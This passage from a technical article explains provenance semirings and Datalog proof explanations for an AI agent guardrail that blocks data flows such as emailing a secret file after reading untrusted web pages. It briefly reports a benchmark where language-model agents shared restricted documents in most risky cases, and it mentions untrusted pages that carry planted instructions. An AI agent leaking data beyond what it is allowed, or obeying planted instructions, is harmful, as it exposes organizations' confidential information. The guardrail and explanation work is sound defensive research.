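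A high count from the counting semiring is easy to misread, because it may reflect only repetition in the policy. With the padded taint rule, the count for the same email would be 4, although there are still only two minimal witnesses.

Minimum cost has a related weakness because it counts a fact's cost each time the fact is used. At one minute per fact, the polynomial x7·d6²·u6·s6 comes to five minutes because it includes d6 twice, but a reviewer would have only four facts to check. Setting every cost to 1 therefore finds the proof tree with the fewest leaves, which may not give the smallest witness.

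Best probability is the probability of a single proof, so it can be lower than the probability that the denial is justified by one proof or another. If the reviewer's uncertainties are independent, that probability is 0.8·(1 − 0.1·0.4) = 0.768. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) shows that no choice of the two operations would fix this. Its example uses two independent facts, A and B, each with probability 0.5. A query that needs A twice succeeds with probability 0.5, while a query that needs both A and B succeeds with probability 0.25. A semiring on the numbers from 0 to 1 combines only the labels, so it must compute 0.5·0.5 in both cases and give the same answer. The correct method keeps the variables, works out the minimal witnesses, and only then computes a probability (correlated facts need further care).

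### What a shorter record can still answer

A guardrail might store one of the shorter records from Tannen's list, but each supports fewer later questions. Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza set out which questions each record supports. Only the full polynomial can recover a count, because in a record where a + a = a, giving a the value 2 would require 2 + 2 to equal 2. Minimum cost and best probability need exponents but not coefficients, so they can be computed from absorptive polynomials but not from why-provenance. Minimal witnesses are enough for a semiring of clearance levels, which takes the higher level when facts are used together and the lower level when there are alternative proofs. Both proofs of the email's denial use s4, so the result is at least as restricted as the secret file.

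Why-provenance can also give different results depending on whether a fact is replaced by its sources before or after the policy runs. Suppose a policy uses a fact a twice, so the full record is a² and why-provenance stores {a}. Someone later learns that a rests on either of two reports, b or c. Substituting them into the stored record gives {b} and {c}. Running the policy with b + c in place of a gives (b + c)·(b + c), which why-provenance records as {b}, {c} and {b, c}. The full polynomial avoids this problem because it keeps the square, and minimal witnesses avoid it because they drop {b, c}.

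ProvSQL, working software that adds provenance to the PostgreSQL database, already follows the compute-once plan for SQL. *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory on the Design of ProvSQL* dates its first demonstration to 2018. ProvSQL stores one provenance record for each result, in a compact form called a circuit. According to its manual, a user then picks a function, such as why-provenance or lowest-weight derivation, and supplies a table of values for the input rows.

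*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* warns that provenance polynomials don't extend to workflows in which an agent takes many steps and calls external tools. FORGE avoids part of this problem by first recording the steps as facts. The polynomial for the email starts from d2, the recorded fact that the email may depend on the vendor document. The polynomial, and therefore any evaluation of it, would be the same even if the document had no influence on the email.

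### When the proofs never run out

When recursive rules give a fact infinitely many proof trees, the polynomial becomes an infinite sum. A small delegation policy is enough to show the problem:

```
MayAct(t) :- Appointed(t).
MayAct(t) :- Delegates(s, t), MayAct(s).
```

Suppose someone has appointed the operations team (label g), operations delegates to the development team (p), and development delegates back to operations (q). Write A for the label of `MayAct(operations)` and B for the label of `MayAct(development)`. The rules give two equations:

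A = g + q·B

B = p·A

Substituting the second into the first gives A = g + p·q·A, and repeated substitution gives

A = g + g·p·q + g·p²·q² + g·p³·q³ + …

The first term is the appointment, and each later term adds one more pass of the authority around the loop. Green and colleagues call such an expression a formal power series, a sum that assigns a coefficient to every possible monomial and may have infinitely many terms.

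The coefficients can grow as well. Their example uses a rule that joins two paths into a longer path, on a graph where one node has an edge to itself. If s labels that edge, the label v of the path from the node to itself satisfies v = s + v². The solution begins s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵. The coefficient 5 is the number of ways to build a path of four trips around the loop by joining two shorter paths at a time.

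A monomial can have an infinite coefficient. If a policy defines `Trusted` and `Approved` as synonyms, with one rule in each direction, a proof can alternate between them any number of times without using a new fact. Green and colleagues prove that infinite coefficients come only from cycles like this, in which the body of every rule is a single derived fact.

Infinite sums only make sense in semirings that are ω-continuous. This means that every rising sequence of labels has a least upper bound, which + and · preserve, where a ≤ b if a + c = b for some c. The whole numbers meet this requirement only when ∞ is added to them, and the count of reasons why operations may act can then be ∞. Bourgaux and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on Datalog, doubt that such an answer is natural or informative. An administrator would learn little from it except that the policy has a loop.

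The infinite sum has a finite description because the equations are finite. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (2021) defines the full provenance of a Datalog program as a system of such equations. Green and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds proof trees in rounds and marks a fact as having infinitely many proof trees once it appears below itself in one. It returns ordinary polynomials for the remaining facts.

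FORGE's taint and secrecy rules always give ordinary polynomials, because they can't produce circular derivations. The polynomials can still be very long. FORGE links each new model message to every message in the history, so the number of routes from an early document to the latest action can double with each message.

### Absorption

Many questions about policies with loops can be answered without the extra terms. A semiring is absorptive if a + a·b = a for all a and b, so a proof adds nothing if it uses everything another proof uses and something more. The delegation series then simplifies to A = g, and B becomes g·p. This means operations may act because of its appointment, and development may act because of that appointment and one delegation.

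Minimum cost is absorptive as long as costs can't be negative, since min(a, a + b) = a, so a detour never lowers a proof's cost. Best probability is absorptive because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't increase a probability. Minimal witnesses are absorptive by construction. Counting isn't absorptive, because 1 + 1·1 is 2 rather than 1. Why-provenance isn't either, because it keeps both {g} and {g, p, q} for operations.

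Absorptive polynomials keep exponents but are always finite. Tannen derives this from Dickson's lemma, which implies that any infinite collection of monomials in finitely many variables contains one that is a multiple of another. A list with all such multiples removed must therefore be finite. *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic* (2019) adds that these polynomials describe reduced proofs, which makes them useful for explanations. Someone asking why the development team may act presumably wants the proof with one delegation, not the one that goes around the loop three times.

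### Rival definitions for Datalog

Researchers disagree about whether summing over all proof trees is the right definition. *Data Flow Control* (2026), which states data policies for AI agents in terms of provenance polynomials, lists recursion among the operations that have no universally accepted formulation. Bourgaux and colleagues compare six definitions, four of which sum over proof trees but include different trees. The original includes every tree. Two others apply the restrictions already described, one to non-recursive trees and the other to minimal-depth trees. The fourth, the hereditary minimal-depth definition, also requires every subtree to be as shallow as possible. It matches semi-naive evaluation, a standard way of running Datalog that derives each fact only once.

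The three restricted definitions give different labels for A in a small program. Its rules derive A from B and C, B from D, C from E, and E from F. The database already contains C, D, E and F, with the labels c, d, e and f. The non-recursive definition gives A the label c·d + d·e + d·f. Minimal depth drops d·f, because deriving C from F takes an extra step. Hereditary minimal depth also drops d·e, leaving only c·d, because C is already in the database and deriving it adds unnecessary depth.

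The other two definitions assign labels to all the facts at once, without using trees, and require the labels to satisfy the rules. Suppose that, in the counting semiring, two rules derive the same fact, one from a base fact labelled 2 and the other from a base fact labelled 3. The all-tree definition gives 5. The "annotated model" definition requires the derived fact's label to be at least 2 for one rule and at least 3 for the other, and takes the smallest number that satisfies both, 3. The "set-annotated model" definition collects the labels in a set and adds up the members, which gives 5. If both base facts were labelled 2, the set would have only one member and the answer would be 2, whereas the all-tree definition would give 4.

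Bourgaux and colleagues test the six definitions against a list of desirable properties. Only the non-recursive definition has them all, but it doesn't correspond to any of the evaluation methods they consider. In absorptive semirings, the all-tree, non-recursive and two model-based definitions always agree. The choice among these four therefore matters if a guardrail reports the number of proofs, but not if it reports minimal witnesses or the lowest-weight proof.

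The two depth-based definitions can differ from the rest even in absorptive semirings, and the what-if test does not work reliably with them. Suppose again that the web page reached the email only through an intermediate summary. The proof through the vendor document is then shallower, so the minimal-depth record of the denial is x·d2·u2·d4·s4. An administrator who decides to trust the vendor sets u2 to 0, gets 0, and concludes that the email can go out, but the rules still block it because of the web page. A guardrail that relies on Soufflé's minimal-depth trees should therefore run the rules again before reporting that a change would lift a block.

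## What is the minimal set of messages and tool calls?

W₂ and W₃ are sets of facts, but someone reviewing the blocked email will have a log of messages and tool calls and will want a short list of entries to read. One substitution translates the facts into events. Deciding when the resulting list is minimal is harder, because the reviewer may want the events that prove the violation, the events whose removal would undo it, or the events that mattered most, and these sets differ for this email.

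### From facts to events

The how-provenance of the denial was

Deny(e5) = x·d2·u2·d4·s4 + x·d3·u3·d4·s4

To get events, replace each variable with the event that its fact describes. So x becomes e5, u2 becomes e2, u3 becomes e3 and s4 becomes e4. The `DependsOn` facts each concern two events, and the simplest treatment is to take them as given and replace them with 1, the label for untracked facts. The result is

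Deny(e5) = e2·e4·e5 + e3·e4·e5

This gives two event witnesses, {e2, e4, e5} and {e3, e4, e5}. Both contain the secret file e4 and the email e5, so every proof of the violation needs them. The third event can be either the vendor document e2 or the web page e3. The user's request e1 is in neither witness.

Alternatively, we can replace a dependency with the product of its two events, so that d2 becomes e2·e5. For this email, the event witnesses stay the same once repeated variables are merged. The choice matters when another message lies on the route. Suppose again that the web page reached the email only through a summary, m. Taking dependencies as given still yields {e3, e4, e5}, which shows where the taint came from, while the product yields {e3, m, e4, e5}, which also shows how it traveled. In FORGE the difference often disappears because its links to the whole message history usually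 include a route that skips the summary, so m drops out of the minimal set.

A guardrail should translate facts into events before it minimizes, and a small case shows why. An agent reads a secret file, e4, and an untrusted email from a customer, e6, and then tries to send a summary, e7, to an outside address. The policy has one extra rule for recognizing secrets:

```
HasSecret(e) :- NamesCustomer(e), HasAccountNumber(e).
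```

The customer's email meets both conditions. With dependencies taken as given, the denial has two minimal witnesses:

| Facts | Number of facts | Events |
|---|---|---|
| `ExternalSend(e7)`, `UntrustedInput(e6)`, `SensitiveInput(e4)` | 3 | e4, e6, e7 |
| `ExternalSend(e7)`, `UntrustedInput(e6)`, `NamesCustomer(e6)`, `HasAccountNumber(e6)` | 4 | e6, e7 |

The three-fact set is the smallest witness, the one with the fewest facts, but it covers more events than the four-fact set. (If dependency facts counted too, each set would have five.) The events it covers are not a minimal set, because e6 and e7 are enough without e4. A guardrail that picked the smallest set of facts and then translated it into events would send the reviewer to a file that wasn't needed to trigger the block.

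### What would undo the block?

A removal set is a set of events whose removal makes the violation disappear. For the blocked vendor email, the minimal removal sets are {e4}, {e5} and {e2, e3}. They can be read off the polynomial after factoring it:

Deny(e5) = e5·e4·(e2 + e3)

Here · means "and" and + means "or", so the denial requires the email, the secret file, and at least one of the two untrusted sources. Removing the email, the secret file, or both untrusted sources would lift the block.

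A removal set is a hitting set for the witnesses, which means it shares at least one event with every witness. If a set R misses a witness, that witness remains after the removal, and the rules still derive the denial from it. If R hits every witness, no complete witness remains, so the rules cannot derive the denial. This argument assumes rules without negation. The relationship also holds in reverse, since the minimal sets that hit all the minimal removal sets {e4}, {e5} and {e2, e3} are exactly the two event witnesses.

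A single witness is therefore a poor guide to what to change. A user who is told only about the vendor document and the secret file might start again without the vendor document, and the guardrail would block the email again because of the web page. The removal sets show that the user must leave out either the secret file or both untrusted sources. (Removing {e5} means not sending the email, which the guardrail has already ensured.) "Removal" here means running the rules again on a shorter record, which doesn't show whether the model would still have tried to send the email without the vendor document.

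*Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (Zhao, Subotić and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which a change to a program makes an analysis tool raise an alarm. It represents the change as facts inserted into or deleted from a Datalog database, and the alarm as an unwanted fact that the rules derive. The system computes a fault localization, a part of the change sufficient to reproduce the alarm, and a rollback suggestion, a part of the change that clears the alarm when withdrawn. These correspond to a witness and a removal set. In the paper's example, a programmer adds two assignments, and a variable for an ordinary user's session can then refer to the administrator's secure session. The second assignment alone causes the alarm, so both outputs contain only that assignment. When an alarm has several derivations, the two outputs can differ.

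To find a rollback, the system collects all non-circular proof trees of the unwanted fact and turns them into an integer linear program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints. Each fact gets a variable that is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. A rule application that derives h from t₁, …, tₖ becomes the constraint

t₁ + … + tₖ − h ≤ k − 1

which forces h to be 1 whenever all the facts it rests on are 1. The program sets the unwanted fact to 0 and keeps as many of the changed facts as it can.

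Applied to the email, with x and the dependencies fixed at 1, and with T and H standing for `Tainted(e5)` and `HasSecret(e5)`, the program reduces to this:

maximize u2 + u3 + s4, subject to u2 ≤ T, u3 ≤ T, s4 ≤ H and T + H ≤ 1

Under the last constraint, the email can't be both tainted and secret. The best solution drops s4 and keeps u2 and u3, so the program suggests removing the secret file. If a reviewer needs the file, they can fix s4 at 1, and the program will drop the other two instead.

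Zhao and colleagues built this method on an extended version of Soufflé, the engine that FORGE uses. They tested it on 11 Java programs with an analysis of about 850 rules, which derives roughly 25 million facts per program. Each test changed 100 input facts and picked a set of resulting faults to repair. They compared the method with delta debugging, which repeatedly reruns the analysis on parts of the change without using information from inside the engine. The new method was 26.9 times faster by geometric mean. It found smaller repairs in 27% of the 44 tests and a larger one in one test.

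That average overstates how useful the method is for explaining blocks. In eight tests, the only faults were missing facts, and restoring a missing fact takes one proof tree and no optimization. The speedups in those tests ranged from about 220 to nearly 9,000 times. The other 36 tests more closely resemble a guardrail denial. The geometric mean of their published speedups is about 10, and a typical repair took around 80 seconds. In three of these 36, the method was slower than delta debugging because the faults had so many proof trees, and the slowest took over an hour. Guardrail databases are usually far smaller, but the number of proof trees can be a problem for them too.

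For rules without negation, the suggestion is always a smallest removal set within the change. Restricting the search to the latest change could also be useful in a guardrail. If the guardrail considered only events since the last external send it allowed, the suggestion would identify what turned an acceptable run into a violation.

### What mattered most?

Neither witnesses nor removal sets rank the events. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, provide a ranking by adapting definitions of causality from Joseph Halpern, Judea Pearl and Hana Chockler. They divide the database into endogenous facts, which are candidates for being causes, and exogenous facts, which form a fixed background. For an answer to a query without negation, the definitions are:

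- A fact t is a counterfactual cause if removing t alone removes the answer.
- A fact t is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other endogenous facts such that the answer survives the removal of Γ but not the further removal of t. The set Γ is called a contingency.
- The responsibility of a cause t is ρ(t) = 1 / (1 + |Γ|), where Γ is the smallest contingency for t. Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0.

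These definitions also work with events in place of facts. Removing e4 alone lifts the block, so its contingency is empty and its responsibility is 1. The same is true of e5. Removing e2 lifts the block only if e3 is also removed, so its smallest contingency is {e3} and its responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. By symmetry, e3 also has responsibility 1/2. The user's request e1 has responsibility 0 because there is no contingency under which removing it lifts the block.

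An event and its contingency together form a removal set, so the event's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains it. For e2, that set is {e2, e3}, which gives a responsibility of 1/2.

Meliou and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a film database. A user asks for the genres of films directed by anyone named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's dark fantasies, and is surprised to see musicals. The film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors, Tim, David and Humphrey Burton, each have responsibility 1/3. Humphrey Burton's *Manon Lescaut* has only 1/5, because it becomes decisive only after Tim, David and two of Humphrey's other films are removed. From the top of the ranking, the user can see Tim Burton's one musical and that the query matched three different people.

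In a guardrail, an event's responsibility measures how easily other events could replace it, not how much it is to blame. If the agent had read ten untrusted pages before the email, each page would have a responsibility of 1/10, including the one that contained a planted instruction. The secret file's responsibility would still be 1. The scores also aren't shares of a total, since those for the original email add up to 3 rather than 1.

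The scores also depend on which facts count as background. If a company can't stop its agents from reading web pages, it might treat e3 as exogenous. Setting e3 to 1 turns the polynomial into e2·e4·e5 + e4·e5, where the first term is redundant because it contains the second. The vendor document is then no longer a cause. Meliou and colleagues prove that for conjunctive queries, which correspond to single non-recursive rules, the actual causes are the facts that remain after setting the exogenous facts to true and deleting the redundant terms.

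Finding the causes is therefore easy, but ranking them can be hard. For the query R(x, y), S(y, z), Meliou and colleagues compute responsibility by treating each fact as a pipe in a network and finding the fewest pipes whose removal separates the two ends (a minimum cut). For the triangle query R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x), they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large database. For queries made of several alternative non-recursive rules, *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (2015) reports that deciding whether a fact is a cause is tractable, but deciding whether its responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete.

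The toxic-flow rules are recursive, but their smallest removal sets are easy to compute. To lift the block and keep the email, a user must disconnect the email from either every untrusted source or every secret. Finding the smallest way to do each is a minimum-cut problem on the event graph, so a guardrail can solve both and suggest the smaller cut.

Which notion to report depends on what the reader needs to know:

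| Question | Notion | Answer for the blocked email |
|---|---|---|
| What proves the violation? | Minimal event witness | {e2, e4, e5} or {e3, e4, e5} |
| What does every proof need? | Events in every witness | e4 and e5 |
| What would undo it? | Minimal removal set | {e4}, {e5} or {e2, e3} |
| What mattered most? | Responsibility | 1 for e4 and e5, 1/2 for e2 and e3 |

An auditor checking that the block was correct needs only one witness, while a user who still wants to send a summary needs the removal sets. Responsibility is better for sorting a long list, for example when a security team wants to know which files are repeatedly an indispensable part of blocked actions.

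### Facts that belong to no message

In the email example, every fact corresponds to an event, but some facts, such as a user's role, don't correspond to any event. Palumbo and colleagues count roles, file classifications, approvals and organizational relationships as domain facts, which can decide a case without appearing in any message.

In one case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which is a headcount-planning document that human resources (HR) has put there temporarily. Only HR and management may see it. The request is reasonable and nobody has attacked the agent, but sharing the sheet breaks company policy. The violation depends on the sheet's permitted audience and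 Liu's role, which are found only in the company's records.

Wu and Gong built a benchmark of 60 violations and 60 matched safe cases, in which no tool result contains policy labels. Five language models, told to complete requests quickly, committed violations in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Adding general policy rules to the prompt reduced total violations from 286 to 122 across the 300 risky runs, but the models still lacked the facts about particular files and people. Their guardrail, Sentinel, checks each action against a graph of the organization's documents, people and projects. It classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that examined only visible content. Sentinel had complete and correct records, which few companies could supply.

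Sentinel's explanations include these outside facts. In another case, the agent reads a partner overview and an internal financial report, then tries to email a combined summary to an outside contact, Tom Lee. The block message lists the report with the scope "Internal" and Lee with the scope "External". An explanation limited to messages and tool calls would show only that the agent read the report and tried to send the email, and a reader would have to guess why the email was blocked.

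The substitution can handle such facts if they keep variables of their own. In the version of the toxic-flow policy that Palumbo and colleagues tested, a file is untrusted because its path is on a list of untrusted locations. So u2 combines two things: the agent read the file, and someone classified its location. Suppose both of the email's untrusted sources were files in one folder, and let f stand for the folder's classification. Then

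Deny(e5) = f·e4·e5·(e2 + e3)

The folder's classification, f, is in every witness and has responsibility 1, while each file has only 1/2. {f} is also a removal set, so if the folder is misclassified, correcting that one entry would lift the block. Replacing f with 1 would omit the most useful item from the explanation and leave only a list of messages.

Facts about the outside world can also change. HR may move the reference sheet out of the folder the next day, and a reviewer who checks its location afterward will find nothing wrong. A guardrail therefore has to save the values it used along with the explanation.

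### When there are too many explanations

Long runs can have an enormous number of minimal witnesses. In a run of 20 events where each event depends on all the earlier ones, taint from an untrusted first event can reach the last event directly or through any selection of the 18 events in between, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 routes. Each route is a separate derivation with its own minimal set of `DependsOn` facts, because dropping any edge breaks the route. If the first event is also secret and the last is an external send, any taint route can combine with any secret route, so the denial has 2³⁶ proof trees, or nearly 69 billion.

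There is only one explanation at the level of events. Setting the dependencies to 1 reduces the taint polynomial to 262,144·e1, and dropping the coefficient leaves e1, which means the last event is tainted because of the first. Stopping the taint by deleting dependencies would require deleting at least 19 of the 190, but removing the first event is enough. The dependencies are also only possible influences, so listing thousands of routes through them would give a false impression of detail.

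If many explanations remain, a guardrail can show a varied selection, as Calautti and colleagues propose. Given an answer and a number k, they look for the k members of the why-provenance with the greatest total pairwise distance. They prove that this problem is NP-hard even for one fixed query with a single rule.

The exact method writes the conditions for a valid explanation as an integer linear program, makes k copies of it, one for each explanation, and adds variables that count the facts on which each pair of copies differs. The tests used 100 randomly chosen answers per database, from scenarios that included social networks, medical data and the analysis of large programs. For up to three explanations, the method usually finished in seconds, though some cases took minutes. With four or five, many runs on the harder databases exceeded the ten-minute limit. There are N-choose-k ways to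 pick k of N explanations, and this number grows too fast.

The faster alternative is a greedy method that picks one explanation, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen. It guarantees at least half of the best possible total distance (a 2-approximation). The great majority of runs took well under a second, and the method scaled up to k = 10. For three or more explanations, the results were nearly optimal on average. The worst average was for pairs of explanations in a Facebook network, where the best total was 1.4 times the greedy one. Calautti and colleagues could compare the totals only where the exact method had finished, so the hardest cases are missing.

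The Facebook test is also the closest to a guardrail, because it finds people connected by a chain of links, just as the taint rules find events connected by a chain of dependencies. On such chains, maximizing the distance between sets of facts can favor poor explanations. In the 20-event run, the most diverse pair of routes has a distance of 28. One route visits every event in turn, using 19 dependencies, and the other skips almost every second event, using 9 other dependencies. Neither includes the single direct dependency, which is the easiest route to understand, and both lead back to the same untrusted event.

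Choosing diverse witnesses is more useful after translating them to events. Suppose ten untrusted pages and five secret files, each a separate event, reach a blocked email. There are 50 event witnesses, one for each pair of a page and a file. Three chosen arbitrarily might all include the same file. The three most diverse would include three different pages and three different files, giving a reviewer a much better idea of what was in the agent's context.

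## How is an explanation computed, and at what cost?

A guardrail has to compute only the explanations it will show, and some take far more computation than others. Finding one proof that the email broke the policy takes little more work than reaching the verdict. For some other questions about the same block, no known method is fast for every policy and trace.

### A fixed policy and a growing trace

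An administrator writes a policy once, while the trace grows with every message. The matching measure in database theory is data complexity, which is how the computation required grows with the number of facts when the rules are fixed.

By this measure, computing a verdict takes little time. For any fixed set of Datalog rules, evaluation takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of facts. *Evaluating Datalog over Semirings* (Zhao, Deep and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into two phases. The first replaces the variables in the rules with constants to produce a list of concrete rule applications. The second works out what follows from them, which for ordinary Datalog takes time proportional to the length of the list. Rule R2 of the toxic-flow policy needs one application per `DependsOn` fact, so it needs 190 applications for the earlier 20-event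 run, which has 190 dependencies. Without recursion, evaluation is in AC⁰, a class of problems that a machine with enough processors could solve in a constant number of parallel steps.

Why-provenance can be much harder to compute. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* studies the problem of deciding whether a given set of database facts is exactly the set used by some proof tree for a given answer. For recursive rules, this problem is NP-complete. Every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, but for some policies, deciding the answer is as hard as any problem in NP. The problem remains NP-complete for linear recursive rules, whose bodies each contain at most one derived fact. Without recursion, it drops to AC⁰.

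The difficulty is that a proof must use exactly the facts in the candidate set, and fitting them all into one derivation can be like planning a tour that visits every city once. The paper uses this tour problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, to prove hardness for unambiguous proof trees. Without recursion, a fixed policy allows only finitely many shapes of proof, ignoring the names of constants, so a single fixed query can test whether the candidate set matches one of them with no facts left over.

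A minimal witness is always in the why-provenance, and it is easy to test for one by running the rules on the candidate set, then rerunning them with each fact left out in turn. A set that doesn't yield the denial is never in the why-provenance. The hard cases are sets that yield the denial but contain facts it doesn't need. A guardrail can usually avoid these cases, because someone reading about a blocked email has little use for such sets.

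For FORGE's toxic-flow rules, even the padded sets are easy to test. Every proof of a denial follows one route to the blocked action from an untrusted event and one from a secret event. If a candidate set has exactly one fact of each other kind, the test only has to check whether two such routes can cover all its `DependsOn` facts. A network-flow algorithm can do this by sending one unit of flow from each source to the action and requiring at least one unit along every listed dependency. Other recursive policies may not allow this shortcut.

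### Why a short certificate always exists

The natural certificate for a support is its proof tree, but proof trees can be exponentially large, and some go around a loop any number of times. The paper shows that a proof DAG (directed acyclic graph) of polynomial size can always replace the tree. A proof DAG obeys the same rules as a proof tree, except that a fact needed in several places can appear once, with several arrows leading to it. The conversion takes three steps:

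1. **Shorten the tree.** On a very long path, some fact must occur more times than the database has facts. Going down the path, the subtree at each occurrence uses the same base facts as the one above it or fewer, and the set can't shrink that many times. Two occurrences must therefore have subtrees with the same support. Putting the lower subtree in place of the upper one shortens the path and leaves the support of the whole tree unchanged.
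2. **Limit the variety.** The tree may still derive one fact in a great many ways. To prevent this, mark one path from the root to a leaf for each fact in the support. Wherever a branch leaves the marked paths, replace it with a standard proof of the same fact, chosen once and reused everywhere. The marked paths still reach every fact in the support, and each derived fact now has only polynomially many different subtrees.
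3. **Merge identical subtrees.** The result is a DAG of polynomial size with the same support.

Unambiguous proof trees need only the last step, because all occurrences of a fact already have identical subtrees.

### One explanation or the smallest one

Finding one minimal witness takes polynomial time, since the procedure that drops facts one at a time evaluates the rules once per fact. Finding a witness with the fewest facts is a different problem. Ceylan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues analyze minimal sets of facts in *Explanations for query answers under existential rules* (2025), for an extension of Datalog whose rules can also assert that some unnamed object exists. They treat explanations with the fewest facts, and preferences based on weights, separately in *Preferred Explanations for Ontology-Mediated Queries under Existential Rules*.

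The smallest witness can be hard to find even with only the accessibility rules. Suppose a request has n requirements and each of several documents meets some of them. A fact `S(p)` records document p, and `T(p, p, r)` records that p meets requirement r. Other `T` facts combine the requirements, two at a time, until the last one yields the answer. Every minimal witness contains n facts linking requirements to documents and n − 1 facts combining the requirements. Only the number of documents varies, so the smallest witness uses the fewest documents that together meet every requirement. Finding those documents is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

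The smallest witness is also easy to find for the toxic-flow rules. In that witness, the untrusted route and the secret route meet at some event, possibly the blocked action itself, and follow the same path from there. For each event, a guardrail can add up the shortest distances from an untrusted source to the event, from a secret source to the event, and from the event to the blocked action. The event with the lowest total is the meeting point in the smallest witness.

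For a fixed policy without negation, the costs compare as follows:

| Task | Without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a verdict | AC⁰ | polynomial time |
| Find one proof or one minimal witness | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Test whether a set is a minimal witness | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Test whether a set is in the why-provenance | AC⁰ | NP-complete for some policies |
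| Find a smallest witness | polynomial time | NP-hard for some policies |
| List all minimal witnesses | polynomial time | exponential in the worst case, because there can be exponentially many |

### Soufflé's annotations

An ordinary Datalog engine keeps the facts it derives but not their proofs. The obvious remedy is to store each fact's immediate premises with it. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) reports that this approach increases memory use by a factor of up to 100 on a small graph problem.

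Their own method, built into Soufflé, adds only two numbers to each fact: the number of the rule that derived it and the height of its lowest proof tree. (Height is the same measure as depth.) Base facts have height 0. For a derived fact t,

h(t) = the minimum, over all derivations of t, of 1 + the greatest height among the premises

If a later round finds a lower proof, Soufflé updates both numbers. For the blocked email, it would store these:

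| Derived fact | Rule | Height |
|---|---|---|
| `Tainted(e2)`, `Tainted(e3)` | R1 | 1 |
| `HasSecret(e4)` | R3 | 1 |
| `Tainted(e5)` | R2 | 2 |
| `HasSecret(e5)` | R4 | 2 |
| `Deny(e5)` | R5 | 3 |

Soufflé rebuilds a proof only when someone asks for it, one level at a time. For `Deny(e5)`, it looks up R5 and searches the stored facts for premises that fit the rule and have a height below 3. It then does the same for each derived premise. To explain `Tainted(e5)`, it looks for an event that e5 depends on and whose `Tainted` fact has a height below 2. Both e2 and e3 qualify, and Soufflé stops at the first match, so the storage order in its index determines whether the explanation includes the vendor document or the web page.

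The 2019 paper tested the annotations on Doop, a large analysis of Java programs. On average, evaluation took 1.27 times as long and used 1.45 times as much memory. The journal version, *Debugging Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2020), gives overall averages of 1.31 for time and 1.76 for memory. These are higher because it keeps the same Doop measurements and adds tests on Ddisasm, a disassembler written largely in Datalog, where the averages were 1.39 and 2.60. Ddisasm needed so much memory because searching for premises required extra indexes, and one table went from three indexes to nine.

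In the worst case, Soufflé may have to lower the height of every fact repeatedly, and the extra work grows with the square of the number of facts. The experiments suggest that this is rare. Rebuilding a proof takes less than a millisecond per node on average, but proofs can be unmanageably large. Some of the Doop proofs were more than 300 levels high, and a fragment of 20 levels could contain over 15,000 nodes, so the tool lets users expand a few levels at a time. FORGE's proofs should be much shallower because it has direct links to the whole message history.

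With Soufflé's annotations, any derived fact can be explained after a single evaluation. An older method by Deutch and colleagues rewrites the rules to record only proofs that match a pattern chosen in advance, and the rewritten rules have to run again for each new pattern. In the journal paper's comparison, the time and memory of the two methods differed by at most 2%. Soufflé's flexibility is less of an advantage for a guardrail, because it is clear from the start that people will mostly ask about `Deny`.

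A reviewer may care more about how long a proof takes to check than about its height. *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* adapts Donald Knuth's generalization of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the lowest-cost proof. It settles derived facts in order of cost. With the reviewer's checking times from before (five minutes for u2, two for u3 and one for every other fact), the method settles `HasSecret(e4)` at 1 minute, `Tainted(e3)` and `HasSecret(e5)` at 2, and `Tainted(e5)` at 3, through the web page. It reaches `Tainted(e2)` only at 5 minutes. Adding premises never lowers a cost, so a proof of `Tainted(e5)` through `Tainted(e2)` can't take less time than the one already found. The method then settles the denial at 6 minutes. The implementation extends Soufflé, and its overhead over plain evaluation is fairly moderate in many cases.

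### Writing the proof into the fact

*DALEQ* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2025) obtains proofs from Soufflé more simply, using only the rules. DALEQ compares Java class files from different builds of the same source code. When it classifies two differing files as equivalent, it has to show a security engineer why.

Every fact in DALEQ has an identifier in its first column. When a rule derives a new fact, it builds the new identifier from its own name and the identifiers of its premises. For example, a rule that ignores the bytecode version turns `F42` into `R_REMOVE_BYTECODE_VERSION[F42]`. A small parser later converts the text into a tree for the report. (An identifier has no place for a negated condition, because there is no fact to name.)

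With the short labels as identifiers, the email's denial through the vendor document would become

`R5[x,R2[d2,R1[u2]],R4[d4,R3[s4]]]`

This text contains the whole proof, so a guardrail could write it directly to a log. But the identifier is part of the fact, so Soufflé treats two derivations of `Deny(e5)` as two different facts. It would store one for the derivation through the vendor document and another for the derivation through the web page. In the 20-event run, where taint can take 262,144 routes, the last event would need 262,144 `Tainted` facts. With the delegation loop between the operations and development teams, evaluation would never stop, because each pass around the loop would create a longer identifier. Datalog's guarantee of stopping doesn't cover rules that build new text. DALEQ's technique therefore best suits policies with short, non-circular derivations and few alternatives.

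### Listing explanations with a SAT solver

If a reviewer wants several explanations, a program can generate them one by one. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* does this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

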